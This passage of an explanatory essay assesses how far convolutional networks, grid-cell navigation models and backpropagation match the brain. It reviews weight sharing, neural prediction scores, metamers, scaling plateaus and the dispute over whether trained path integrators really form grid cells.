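### Do neurons share weights?

Weight sharing didn't come from Hubel and Wiesel. For each training pattern, the neocognitron selected the S-cells that responded most strongly and strengthened their active inputs. Every other cell that detected the same feature then received an identical change, wherever it was in the layer. Fukushima admitted that nobody knew whether real synapses change in this way, or how they could.

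As indirect support, Fukushima pointed to the optic tectum, a visual area in fish and amphibians. When experimenters remove half of it, the nerve fibers from the eye grow back into an orderly, compressed map on the remaining half. Asian Scientist's *The Maverick Who Gave Machines The Gift Of Sight* (2021) reports that this regrowth inspired the method for keeping connections shared. But the regrowth shows only that fibers can keep their arrangement, which is a much weaker condition than weight sharing's requirement that synapses far apart have the same strength.

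From the start, the network that brought the visual cortex into engineering contradicted what biologists knew about synapses. *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018) finds no empirical support for precise sharing of weights between neurons, though it describes the other half of the design, in which each neuron samples a small area, as very realistic. This is a good example of what Samuel Gershman meant by loose inspiration.

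Weight sharing also makes a real difference to performance. In *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks*, Pogodin, Lillicrap and colleagues (2021) compared a convolutional network with a "locally connected" one, in which each unit sees a small patch but has its own weights. They then tried two ways to close the performance gap between them. One was to show the locally connected network many shifted copies of every picture. The other was to add a sleep-like phase, in which sideways connections give groups of neurons the same input while a Hebbian-type rule pulls their weights towards the group's average.

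| Network | Accuracy, 10 categories | Accuracy, 100 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 88.3% | 59.2% |
| Locally connected | 80.9% | 49.8% |
| Locally connected, 16 shifted copies | 85.0% | 55.9% |
| Locally connected, sleep after every batch | 87.4% | 58.7% |

The sleep phase nearly closes the gap, but only if it happens often. With sleep after every hundredth batch of pictures, accuracy on the easier test fell to 82.0%. To save time, Pogodin and colleagues set the weights directly to their average in these experiments, after smaller simulations showed that the rule would bring them close to it. Ott, Linstead and colleagues (2019) were more optimistic about shifted images in *Learning in the Machine*, where their networks without weight sharing matched standard ones when the training pictures moved around, as in a video.

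Constant eye movements might therefore give neurons roughly similar weights without any copying. These simulations show that a brain could approximate weight sharing, but no one has observed this in a real brain. *Score Broadcast and Decorrelation* (2026) still calls exact sharing difficult to reconcile with synapses that change using only local information.

### Learned edges in V1

Networks had produced brain-like features well before AlexNet. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a model to rebuild small patches of nature photographs by adding up a set of basic patterns, using as few of them as possible for each patch. This is called sparse coding. If φᵢ is a pattern and aᵢ is how much of it the model uses, training minimises

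E = Σ (patch − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ)

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt patch, pixel by pixel. In the second, the penalty S grows with the size of aᵢ, so each pattern the model uses adds to the penalty, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The patterns began as random noise, but after training most were small edges at various angles and sizes, much like the features that simple cells respond to.

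The result was impressive because nobody had put the edges in. But Hubel and Wiesel had described simple cells more than 30 years earlier, and Olshausen and Field set out to explain them. Sparse coding also grew out of theories about how neurons ought to represent the world, so it isn't an engineering technique that was later found in the brain. A closer case came a year later, when Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski applied independent component analysis to photographs of nature and also got edges. This method separates mixed signals, such as two voices recorded by two microphones.

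The first layer of a convolutional network trained to name objects usually contains similar edge-detecting filters. Such different training goals would be unlikely to all produce edge detectors unless natural images favoured them. This supports the idea that visual systems converge on similar representations, but it also means that edge detectors in V1 are very weak evidence about the learning rule that produced them.

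### Predicting V4 and IT

The higher areas were a harder test, because nobody had a good description of what their neurons respond to. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 while two macaques looked at 5,760 images. Each image showed an object, such as a chair or a face, often at an odd angle or size, against an unrelated background.

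The team also ran thousands of convolutional networks on these images. They measured how well each network's output supported object recognition, and how well an encoding model based on that output predicted the IT sites' responses. Networks that were better at recognition tended to predict IT better. The correlation was 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen designs and 0.78 among networks the team optimized for recognition without using brain data.

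They then built a four-layer network that recognised objects about as well as was possible from the IT recordings. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below explained 51.7% in V4, more than the top layer did. This second result is especially good evidence, because V4 neurons show little preference for object categories and nobody had optimised that layer to resemble any part of the brain. The network also predicted IT better than a hypothetical model given every object's correct category, so the match doesn't come only from sorting objects into the same groups.

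Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, compared 37 model representations with brain scans from people and recordings from monkeys, using fewer than 100 pictures. Their method needs no fitted mapping between model and brain. For every pair of pictures, they measured how differently a brain area responded to the two, then compared the resulting table of differences directly with each model's table.

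AlexNet, trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs, came closest to human IT, and its higher layers matched IT better than its lower ones. It reached the noise ceiling only after Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte recombined its features to emphasise the divisions between animate and inanimate, face and non-face, and body and non-body. Unlike IT, the models trained without labels didn't group human and animal faces together. The researchers suggested that a network might need intensive training with labels to resemble IT.

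That suggestion hasn't held up well. Networks such as DINOv2 learn from unlabelled pictures, roughly by being trained to represent different views of the same picture in similar ways. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) found in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* that widely used networks of this kind match brain recordings about as well as other large models. This makes the resemblance more biologically plausible, since monkeys learn to see without captions.

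Training affects which layers of a network match which visual areas, even when the labels make no difference. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared copies of one network trained on different visual tasks. In most of them, V1 matched a lower layer than V4 did, consistent with the order of the areas in the brain. Both areas matched the same layer in an untrained copy and in copies trained on a few of the tasks, such as finding edges or solving jigsaw puzzles. The order of the matching layers therefore depends partly on what the network learns to do.

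### Brain-Score and designed images

In 2018 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues introduced Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by their similarity to primate vision. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) used tests from it in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*. For V4 and IT, researchers fit and test encoding models with 2,560 images, and for V1 and V2 they use 315 images of textures. A separate behavioural test measures whether the network confuses the same objects that primates do.

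These tests all measure prediction on images much like those used for fitting. In 2019, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used a network to design new kinds of images. They first fitted the network to recording sites in macaque V4, then changed an image's pixels step by step until the model predicted the strongest possible response at a chosen site. The resulting images looked like strange textures, unlike anything previously shown to the monkeys or the network.

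When the monkeys saw these images, most of the chosen sites fired more than they had for any natural picture, typically by around 40%. The team also tried to activate one site while keeping its neighbours quiet, and partly succeeded. A model that only exploited coincidences in a set of photographs would probably fail this test. The result is the strongest evidence that trained networks capture something real about V4, though a mapping that can be used to raise a neuron's firing may still be wrong about much of what the neuron does.

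### Texture, confounds and metamers

Convolutional networks did poorly on other tests. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested people and networks on pictures with conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. When people chose either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape about 96% of the time, compared with 22% for a standard convolutional network. Training on pictures with scrambled textures largely corrected this, and by 2023 a very large transformer from Google chose the shape 87% of the time. The texture bias therefore came more from training than from a fixed limit of such networks, but the networks with the bias had been scoring well as models of the brain.

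Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made this the centre of a broad critique in 2022. In ordinary photographs, shape and texture go together, so a network that relies on texture can predict the responses of a neuron that relies on shape. They argued that high scores on such photographs therefore can't show that a network and a brain work in the same way, an objection that is hard to answer with more scores of the same kind. They wanted researchers to change one property at a time, as psychologists do, and thought networks explained almost none of the findings from such experiments. That last claim may be too harsh, since Lindsay cites a set of tests based on classic findings about perception and reports that networks resembled biological vision on roughly half of them.

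The most revealing failure involves metamers, physically different stimuli that a system responds to identically. Jenelle Feather and colleagues (2023) started with noise and adjusted it until a chosen layer of a network responded to it almost exactly as it did to a natural image. The network then classified both as the same object. If human vision discards the same information as the network, people should also recognise that object in the adjusted noise.

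Metamers generated from the later layers of standard networks mostly looked like meaningless patterns to people. This was true even for networks trained without labels, and other networks often failed to recognise the metamers too. Networks trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to images produced more recognisable metamers. But how recognisable a network's metamers were had little to do with how well it predicted brain recordings. So a network can accurately predict how neurons respond to photographs and still treat many images as identical when they look completely different to us.

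### When better networks stopped being better models

The 2014 results suggested that models of IT would improve as engineers improved object recognition. In the first version of Brain-Score, this trend was already weaker among networks that got more than about 70% of the contest photographs right. Drew Linsley and colleagues then reported in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) that the most accurate networks had become worse at predicting IT. They found that these networks relied increasingly on parts of the image that IT neurons don't respond to, and that training them to attend to the parts people find important reversed the decline. A later paper, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), states the general conclusion in its title.

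Gokce and Schrimpf tested the effect of scale more systematically by training over 600 networks themselves. They fitted one curve for similarity to the four brain areas and another for similarity to behaviour, where a score of 1 would be a perfect match:

brain areas: S = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

behaviour: S = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

Increasing training computation from 10^17 to 10^19 operations raises the brain score from 0.35 to 0.42, and another hundredfold increase adds only 0.03. Over the same two steps, the behaviour score rises from 0.19 to 0.39 and then to 0.54. On these curves, the brain score never exceeds 0.48, however much computation is used, while the behaviour score keeps improving.

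Scaling up a network makes its mistakes more like a primate's but doesn't make its internal activity much more similar. This is a problem for the view that recognition performance shaped IT, though the curves describe only current designs and training data, and different designs or data might do better. The type of data mattered, since training on handwritten digits barely raised the scores.

Gokce and colleagues extended the work to eight sets of recordings, ranging from electrode recordings in monkeys to brain scans and scalp recordings in people, and the score levelled off in all of them. Further training on brain data improved the score moderately in most cases. The gains carried over to other recordings, so the networks had been missing something that brains share. But the biggest gains came from giving the linear mapping more brain data to learn from. A low score may therefore reflect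 too little data to fit the mapping, as well as a poor model, so 0.48 is not the fraction of the visual cortex that scientists understand.

In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained eight versions of DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns without labels, to test how training, network size and the type of image affect a network's similarity to the brain. Training mattered most, raising the largest version's average correlation with brain scans from 0.03 to 0.09. The correlation at the best-matched point in the brain was 0.45. Size mattered much less: a network with about 50 times as many weights as another scored 0.107, compared with 0.096. Networks trained on ten million satellite images or pictures of cells became more brain-like, but less so than one trained on the same number of ordinary photographs.

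The network also came to resemble V1 early in training and parts of the frontal cortex much later. The regions it matched last tend to be those that grow most between infancy and adulthood, so children may learn to see in a similar order. But Raugel and colleagues had scans only of adults, and difficult features may take any learner longer to learn.

### Why very different networks score alike

A transformer cuts an image into patches and uses attention to relate any patch to any other, so it lacks the convolutional network's built-in preference for nearby pixels. If that preference is what makes a network brain-like, a transformer should be a poor model of V1 and its neighbours. Gokce and colleagues found that transformers did lag behind after minimal training, while CORnet-S, a network with loops modelled on the ventral stream, scored well. With enough training, the gap closed, and some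 transformers overtook CORnet-S.

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, looked for what such networks have in common. They split each network's activity into dimensions, which are independent patterns of variation across images, and examined more than 200,000 dimensions in total. One set of 19 networks had different architectures, including convolutional networks and transformers. Another set of nine shared an architecture but were trained on different tasks. They measured how well each dimension could be predicted from the other networks and from brain scans of eight people.

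Most dimensions were specific to one network and had no counterpart in the brain. The few that appeared in nearly all the networks were also the most brain-like. In the later layers, these shared dimensions grouped images by meaning, with animals, food and people in separate clusters. Untrained networks shared dimensions too, but those mostly reflected simple properties such as brightness and matched the brain much less well. When Chen and Bonner kept only the five or ten most widely shared dimensions of each trained network, its similarity to the brain, measured by comparing pairs of pictures, rose slightly.

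*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with 162 networks and recordings from macaques. The more widely shared a network's dimensions were, the better it predicted IT responses (a correlation of 0.74). Architecture, size and accuracy had no significant effect on how widely a network's dimensions were shared. Even the most universal dimensions did not recur exactly across networks, and the dimensions specific to one network contributed just as much as the shared ones to how that network arranged the images.

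For architecture, the implication is fairly clear. If networks with and without convolution end up with similar scores, a high score for a convolutional network is no evidence that the brain is convolutional. A suitable architecture seems to give a network a head start, which may matter a great deal to an animal that has to learn quickly. (Transformers don't avoid the problem of weight sharing either, because they apply the same weights to every patch.)

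Similar scores could mean that natural images push any good learner towards the same features, which would be real convergence, or that the test is too coarse to tell the networks apart. If five dimensions are enough for a full score, networks can differ in thousands of others without lowering their scores. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that the brain's responses to natural scenes are spread over thousands of dimensions, which different people share, and that methods focused on the strongest few miss most of the information. However, *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) finds that scores still vary considerably within a single brain region, although brain-like networks tend to resemble one another.

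Both explanations are probably partly right. The shared dimensions are real, since untrained networks don't have brain-like ones to the same degree and the finding holds for people and monkeys. But they make up a small part of what either system represents, and metamers show how much the rest can differ. Most of the networks also learned from similar images, photographs that people took of things people find interesting. Chen and Bonner saw shared, brain-like dimensions even among networks trained on different collections, such as faces and places, but they call that analysis preliminary.

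### Verdicts on architecture, representation and learning rule

The architecture of the visual cortex partly matches that of convolutional networks. The cortex has local connections and a rough hierarchy in which tolerance to position grows, but engineers put both into their networks because Hubel and Wiesel had described them, so these features weren't discovered independently. There is no evidence that the cortex uses exact weight sharing. The cortex also has many feedback connections that standard convolutional networks lack, so Lindsay treats these networks as models of only the first moments of seeing.

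The evidence partly confirms that convolutional networks and the visual cortex represent images similarly, and convergence is a reasonable explanation for the similarity. Many groups have used networks trained without brain data to predict the responses of neurons in the ventral stream. Older models did worse on the same recordings, and images designed with a network drove V4 neurons as intended. However, prediction scores have levelled off well below a perfect match, and networks treat some images as identical that people can easily tell apart. The evidence therefore supports a shared core of visual features, but it doesn't show that networks and people see in the same way.

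The claim that the visual cortex learns as these networks do is contested, because other learning rules explain the same data about as well. The 2014 network that made the field well known wasn't trained by backpropagation. Yamins and colleagues drew its filters at random and searched for the settings, such as the spread of the random weights, that gave the best recognition. Networks trained with and without labels now fit the neural data about equally well, and Leutenegger couldn't distinguish four learning rules by their fit to the higher visual areas.

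## Grid cells in networks trained to navigate

Starting in 2018, several groups reported that artificial networks trained to track their position had developed units resembling the brain's grid cells. Neuroscientists had described grid cells in 2005, so here the discovery in the brain came first. The reports would still be evidence of convergence if the networks had developed grids on their own, but researchers have argued since then about whether they did.

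### What grid cells do

A place cell fires in only one or a few spots, but the grid cells that Torkel Hafting and colleagues reported in 2005 each fire in many. These cells are in the medial entorhinal cortex, which provides input to the hippocampus. The spots where each one fires lie at the corners of equilateral triangles that tile the floor. Researchers call this lattice hexagonal because each spot has six nearest neighbours.

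Grid cells belong to groups called modules. All the cells in a module have the same spacing and orientation, but their patterns are shifted relative to one another, so together they cover the whole floor. A rat has only a few modules. The spacing grows by a factor of about 1.4 from one module to the next, with published estimates between 1.2 and 1.7. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, say it is unclear whether a constant ratio fits the data.

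A single grid cell fires at many spots, so its activity can't identify which one an animal is in, but the combined activity of several modules can. In a corridor with 60 positions, a code with one place cell per position needs 60 cells. Three modules that repeat every 3, 4 and 5 positions need only 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 cells, because no combination of active cells recurs within the 60 positions. The code is also easy to update, because a step to the right shifts the activity by one cell in every module, wherever the animal is.

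Path integration means keeping track of position from one's own movements, as people do when they cross a dark room. In 2018 Mariana Gil and colleagues disrupted grid cells in mice by removing a type of receptor from the entorhinal cortex and nearby areas. Other spatial cells still worked, but the mice became worse at path integration. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023), Sorscher, Mel and colleagues still consider the direct evidence thin, because it is hard to separate grid cells from the rest of the region.

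The idea of a repeating code for position didn't come from AI either. In 1997 the neuroscientists Alexei Samsonovich and Bruce McNaughton proposed one in a model of path integration, although their model predicted square lattices. After 2005, theorists wired model networks by hand to produce hexagonal lattices. By training networks instead, researchers could test whether grids would appear without anyone wiring them in.

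### Three reports of grid-like units

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained a network of 100 recurrent units, which can hold a memory by feeding their activity back to one another. At each moment the network received a simulated animal's speed and direction and had to output the animal's x and y coordinates. After training, some units were active when the animal was at regularly spaced locations. Others responded near walls or in parallel bands, as some entorhinal cells do. The wall units appeared first in training, much as border cells mature before grid cells in young rats.

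The lattices in Cueva and Wei's network were rectangular in a square arena and closer to triangular in triangular and hexagonal arenas, whereas rats have hexagonal grids even in square boxes. The network's patterns also repeated only a few times and did not come in a range of spacings. Cueva and Wei identified them by eye. The patterns appeared only when they made two additions to the task. They combined noise in the units with long periods of zero speed that forced the network to remember its position, and they penalized activity to represent the energy used in firing.

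Later in 2018, Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind published a larger model in Nature. They trained it to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells, which fire when an animal faces a particular direction, using mainly velocity signals as input. Grid-like units appeared in a layer just before the output, where dropout silenced half the units at each step. About 23% of the units counted as grid-like, meaning that they had a significant grid score. This score measures roughly how much better a unit's activity map matches itself when rotated by 60° than by 30° or 90°. DeepMind announced that the units had "spontaneously emerged", although they did not appear without dropout or a similar constraint.

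Ben Sorscher and colleagues at Stanford criticised both models in work first published in 2019 and expanded in the 2023 paper. They found that the units in Banino's network had no higher grid scores than smoothed random noise. The network also lost track of its position when the simulated animal walked beyond the arena used in training.

Their own, simpler network received a two-dimensional velocity, passed it to 4,096 recurrent units, and had to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells. The recurrent units could not have negative activity, just as neurons can't have negative firing rates. The simulated place cells had an inhibitory surround, so each was active at its preferred spot and suppressed in a ring around it. Many of the recurrent units developed regular hexagonal grids that closely resembled recordings from animals. A mild penalty on large connection strengths helped the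 network track its position outside the training arena.

### Why the target matters

Sorscher and colleagues explained these grids by setting path integration aside and asking which activity map would help a single hidden unit most in reproducing the targets. The unit's map, g, should minimise

‖P − ggᵀP‖² + σ(g), with gᵀg = 1

P is a table of how active each place cell should be at each location. ggᵀP is the best copy of that table that g alone can produce, so the first term measures the error in that copy. The second term, σ(g), penalises negative activity, and the condition gᵀg = 1 fixes the overall size of g.

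If the place cells cover the floor evenly, the best maps are combinations of waves, each of which looks like parallel stripes of high and low activity. A wave is more useful when the targets contain more of its spatial frequency, which is how closely its stripes are packed. The shape of the targets therefore determines which waves the best maps use.

An ordinary place-cell target is a smooth bump, or Gaussian. It consists mostly of slow variation, and its strongest component has a frequency of zero, which is no pattern at all. An inhibitory surround subtracts a wider bump and so removes the slowest waves. The smooth centre contains few fast waves to begin with, so only a band in the middle is left. The strengths below are for a one-dimensional bump of width 1 with a surround twice as wide and equal in total size:

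| Spatial frequency | Strength in a plain bump | Strength with a surround |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

On a floor, waves of the favoured frequency reduce the copying error equally, whichever direction they run. Without a further constraint, a unit can mix these waves freely, which gives irregular patches. If the targets are very broad compared with the arena, only a few slow waves fit between the walls. These run parallel to the walls and produce square grids like those of Cueva and Wei.

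Requiring activity to be non-negative favors a hexagonal pattern over a square one that would otherwise do equally well. Two equal waves at right angles add up to a square pattern that ranges from −2 to 2. Three equal waves at 60° to one another add up to a pattern whose peaks form a hexagonal lattice. It reaches 3 where the crests meet but never falls below −1.5. These tall peaks and shallow dips suit units whose activity can't go below zero.

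This argument doesn't involve movement. Sorscher and colleagues also got hexagonal grids from a network that received place-cell activity instead of velocity and did no path integration. The explanation therefore depends on the shape of place-cell responses, and real place cells don't seem to have the required surround. According to Dorrell and Whittington, nobody has observed one in the hippocampus, and plain bumps fit the recordings better.

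### Eleven thousand networks

The claim that training a network to path integrate is generally enough to produce grid cells became known as the path integration hypothesis. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested it in *No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience* (2022) by training more than 11,000 networks. They varied the type of recurrent network, the function each unit applied, the training method and the form of the target. The simulated arena was 2.2 metres square, and a network counted as solving the task if its position error was below 10 cm.

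The test favored the hypothesis. A network counted as possibly having grid cells if even one unit had a high enough grid score, and the search concentrated on settings that had worked in earlier papers. Even so, according to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), nearly 90% of the networks learned the task, but only about 10% of those had grid-like activity.

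Whether grids appeared depended mostly on the form of the target. Networks trained to output x and y coordinates, or a distance and an angle, did not develop grids. Neither did networks trained on plain bumps. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the Stanford papers described the surround as a wide bump subtracted from a narrow one of equal height, but the code subtracted one softmax from another, which changes the relative heights. The version in the papers produced no grids. In a dense search of the range where the theory allows grids, only one of 1,086 runs did better than the version in the code. Two more runs with the same settings as that one but different random starting points did poorly.

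Grid formation also depended on the width of the target. In the researchers' summary, grids appeared at a width of 12 cm but not at 11 cm or 13 cm. When grids did form, the target width determined their spacing, so the spacing was the programmer's choice and not a prediction about the brain. Almost every network formed a single module. When the researchers varied the target width gradually to imitate several modules, the ratios between spacings were closer to 1 than to 1.4.

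The most damaging result came when the simulated place cells were made more realistic, with several fields each and a range of sizes. Networks trained with them tracked position as accurately as the others but formed no grids.

Aran Nayebi and colleagues had nevertheless found in 2021 that networks of the Stanford type predicted activity in the mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that such scores depend partly on how many independent patterns a network supplies to the linear mapping that makes the predictions. Their evidence was only a correlation across network types, but other groups found the same relationship in vision and hearing. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, a network can score almost perfectly even if it lacks the region's best-known features.

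Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the research, told the McGovern Institute that reproducing a known result, or "postdiction", is weaker evidence than predicting a new one. Schaeffer and colleagues think it very unlikely that anyone would have predicted grid cells from such networks if the cells had not already been well known.

### The reply and the rejoinder

Sorscher and colleagues replied in November 2022 with *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues answered a year later with *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. The two groups disagreed on four main points.

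**Fine-tuning.** The reply took the criticism to be that earlier work had relied on careful, undisclosed tuning. The rejoinder said it objected not to tuning but to researchers choosing targets that produce grids and then crediting the grids to path integration. Dorrell and Whittington agree that tuning isn't fatal, since the brain could have the right settings, and regard the unrealistic place cells as the bigger problem.

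According to the reply, the Stanford theory already explained which networks would form grids and which would not. According to the rejoinder, however, the theory is about the frequencies in the targets, not about path integration or how networks learn. Some of the theory's predictions also failed. Most networks with suitable targets still formed no grids, and networks without negative activity formed square lattices alongside hexagonal ones.

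The reply included new code in which plain bumps did produce lattices, though square ones. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this code used a more complex network, similar to Banino's, and that the lattices depended on heavy dropout, a high learning rate and a particular training method. Reducing the dropout removed the lattices without making the network worse at path integration. In the simpler network, they tried bumps from 5 to 50 cm wide and got nothing more grid-like than smoothed noise.

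**Sensitivity to width.** The reply showed that grids persisted at widths from 11 to 13 cm in networks of 4,096 units, compared with 1,024 in the original study. The rejoinder repeated the original sweep from 8 to 20 cm with the larger networks and again found that grids appeared at some widths but not others. The claim that a one-centimetre change destroys grids is therefore disputed, but grids still depended on width across the full range.

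The critics have the stronger argument on the central question. Even the Stanford theory implies that a network can solve path integration without forming grids if its targets have the wrong shape. The two sides disagree mainly about how natural the right shape is, and recordings of place cells don't support that shape.

### What path integration adds

Path integration does have something to do with grids. Dorrell and Whittington point out that models without it produce hexagonal cells whose orientations fall into two groups, 30° apart. Real modules don't have this split. When the same models also have to path integrate, the grids line up.

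As in the corridor example, a step can shift activity in the same way everywhere only if the cells in a module have the same pattern at different offsets. This arrangement is inefficient for merely identifying places, because if one cell can't distinguish two places, neither can the whole module. Cells whose patterns were rotated or stretched independently would usually distinguish more places. The cells' alignment is therefore a better clue to path integration than their hexagonal patterns.

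Dorrell and Whittington compared the best codes when there are too few neurons to give every position its own cell. The result depends on path integration and on how training rewards the network for telling places apart:

| Reward for telling places apart | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing as the codes move apart | Place cells | One grid module |
| Levels off once the codes are distinct | Cells with several irregular fields | Several grid modules |

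When there are more neurons than positions, place cells are best in all four cases, so even a network that path integrates needs grid cells only if neurons are scarce.

A group including Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete obtained several modules in 2023 by abandoning place-cell targets altogether. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, in *Self-Supervised Learning of Representations for Space Generates Multi-Modular Grid Cells*, gave a network only velocities and trained its internal code towards four goals:

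- Different places should have clearly different codes.
- The same place should have the same code whichever route led there.
- The codes should take up as little of the available range as possible, leaving room for more places.
- Steps of equal length should change the code by equal amounts in every direction.

The penalty for the first goal is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the codes for two places and σ sets how far apart the codes need to be. With σ = 1, increasing d from 0 to 1 lowers the penalty by 0.39, while increasing it from 3 to 4 lowers it by only 0.01. Training therefore concentrates on places whose codes are still close together, and a second module with a different spacing can separate places that have the same code in the first.

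The network developed three modules. Its grids kept the same spacing in arenas up to 4 metres wide, although the training paths had stayed within 1.2 metres of the start. Without the third goal, only one module formed, and with a much smaller σ, the units became more like place cells. The network clearly improves on the earlier models because nobody had to specify the shape of a place cell. But the researchers took their goals from known mathematical properties of grid codes, so they still had grid cells in mind. They also couldn't say what determines the number of modules, the ratios between them, or whether the lattices are square or hexagonal.

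Other work suggests that similar constraints matter. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) reports that the condition on equal steps was crucial for hexagonal patterns in several types of recurrent network. In *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025), hexagonal patterns appeared in a network that had to path integrate and predict its own future sensory state.

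### Do the networks use their grid cells?

In the leading model of the brain's path integrator, each grid cell excites partner cells that have the same grid pattern but respond only when the animal heads in a particular direction. These partners excite grid cells whose patterns are shifted in that direction, so the activity shifts as the animal moves. Direction-sensitive cells like these exist in the entorhinal cortex, and Dorrell and Whittington cite measurements of spike timing that match the shifted connections.

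Trained networks seem to work differently. Vemund Schøyen, Markus Pettersen and colleagues found that band-like units did the path integration in their networks, which could do it without their grid cells. In 2025 Tianhao Chu and colleagues explained that the networks split movement across the floor into two one-dimensional problems, and that bands are enough to solve each. Grid units then form by combining bands, because the training objective rewards grid-like patterns.

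The Stanford group had found a closer resemblance. In its networks, the possible patterns of activity formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, as they do in recordings of real grid cells. But any module of shifted, repeating grids traces out a torus as the animal moves, so this doesn't show that the network updates its estimate of position the way the brain does.

### Verdicts on the strong and weak claims

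The strong claim that learning to navigate generally produces grid cells has failed. Thousands of networks learned to path integrate without forming grids, including those with the most realistic place cells. As early as 2016, Ingmar Kanitscheider and Ila Fiete had trained networks on difficult navigation tasks without reporting any grids.

The weaker claim is that grids are the best code for an animal that must path integrate and distinguish many places with a limited number of neurons whose firing rates can't be negative. The evidence partly confirms this. Models built on different mathematical assumptions lead to the same conclusion, and disrupting grid cells impairs path integration in mice. However, no trained network has reproduced hexagonal grids, several aligned modules and the direction-sensitive partner cells together. The theories also usually predict regular lattices in three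 dimensions, but recordings show irregularly scattered fields.

This case is weak evidence of convergence because researchers knew what they were looking for and kept adding constraints until it appeared. The hand-built models from neuroscience have a better record of prediction. They implied that grid cells in a module would keep the same relationships to one another in new environments and during sleep, and later recordings confirmed this. The trained networks also match the brain only in representation. Sorscher and colleagues trained theirs with backpropagation but did not intend it as an account of how grid cells develop in the brain.

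## Backpropagation and how neurons might approximate it

Most of the networks that neuroscientists compare with the brain learned by backpropagation, which raises the question of whether neurons could learn that way too. Soon after backpropagation became popular in 1986, critics objected that real neurons couldn't carry it out. According to *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, a 2018 study by Sergey Bartunov and colleagues, work on the question declined sharply from the mid-1990s to 2010. It revived when deep networks trained by backpropagation succeeded at tasks where other approaches had failed.

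A brain could instead send the same error signal to every neuron, roughly as dopamine does, and adjust each synapse by trial and error, depending on whether its activity helped. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, explain that this works badly in large networks because the more neurons there are, the harder it is to detect any one neuron's contribution. Backpropagation avoids the problem by giving each neuron its own error signal.

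### The backward pass

A simple example is a network with one input, two hidden units and one output. The input and its weights to the hidden units are all 1. Each hidden unit passes on its total input if that is positive and otherwise stays at 0, so both have an activity of 1. The weights W from the hidden units to the output are 1 and −0.5, so the output is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The correct answer is 2.5.

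If the error is E = ½(output − target)², its slope with respect to the output is

δ(output) = output − target = 0.5 − 2.5 = −2

The minus sign means that raising the output would lower the error. Raising a hidden unit's activity slightly changes the output by that amount times the unit's weight in W, so the weight also determines how the error changes. The last factor is the slope of the hidden unit's own function, which is 1 while the unit is active and 0 while it is silent. Together these give the backward pass:

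δ(hidden) = Wᵀδ(output) × slope

Wᵀ is the table of weights W with its rows and columns swapped. In a network with several outputs, multiplying by Wᵀ gives each hidden unit the sum of the errors of the outputs it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight. In the example, the hidden errors are 1 × (−2) = −2 and −0.5 × (−2) = 1. The first unit should become more active, and the second should become less active because it pushes the output down.

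The slope for each weight is the δ of the unit it leads to times the activity of the unit it comes from. With a learning rate of 0.1, the input weights become 1.2 and 0.9, the output weights become 1.2 and −0.3, and the output rises to 1.17. A deeper network repeats the backward step for each layer.

### Why neurons seemed unable to do it

The best-known objection concerns Wᵀ. The feedback needs the weights 1 and −0.5 to compute the hidden errors, but those weights belong to synapses that carry signals the other way. Stephen Grossberg named this the weight transport problem in 1987. Two years later, Francis Crick noted that backpropagation, taken literally, seems to need information to travel rapidly back along the axon from each of its synapses. Lillicrap and colleagues report that axons do carry material backwards, but orders of magnitude too slowly. A second set of neurons could carry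 the errors only if their synapses mirrored the forward ones. Brain areas often connect in both directions, but researchers don't believe the connections match that precisely.

Another objection is that errors in backpropagation can be positive or negative, while a neuron can't fire fewer than zero spikes. These errors also don't change the activity of the units they pass through, whereas known feedback connections in the brain affect the activity of the neurons they reach.

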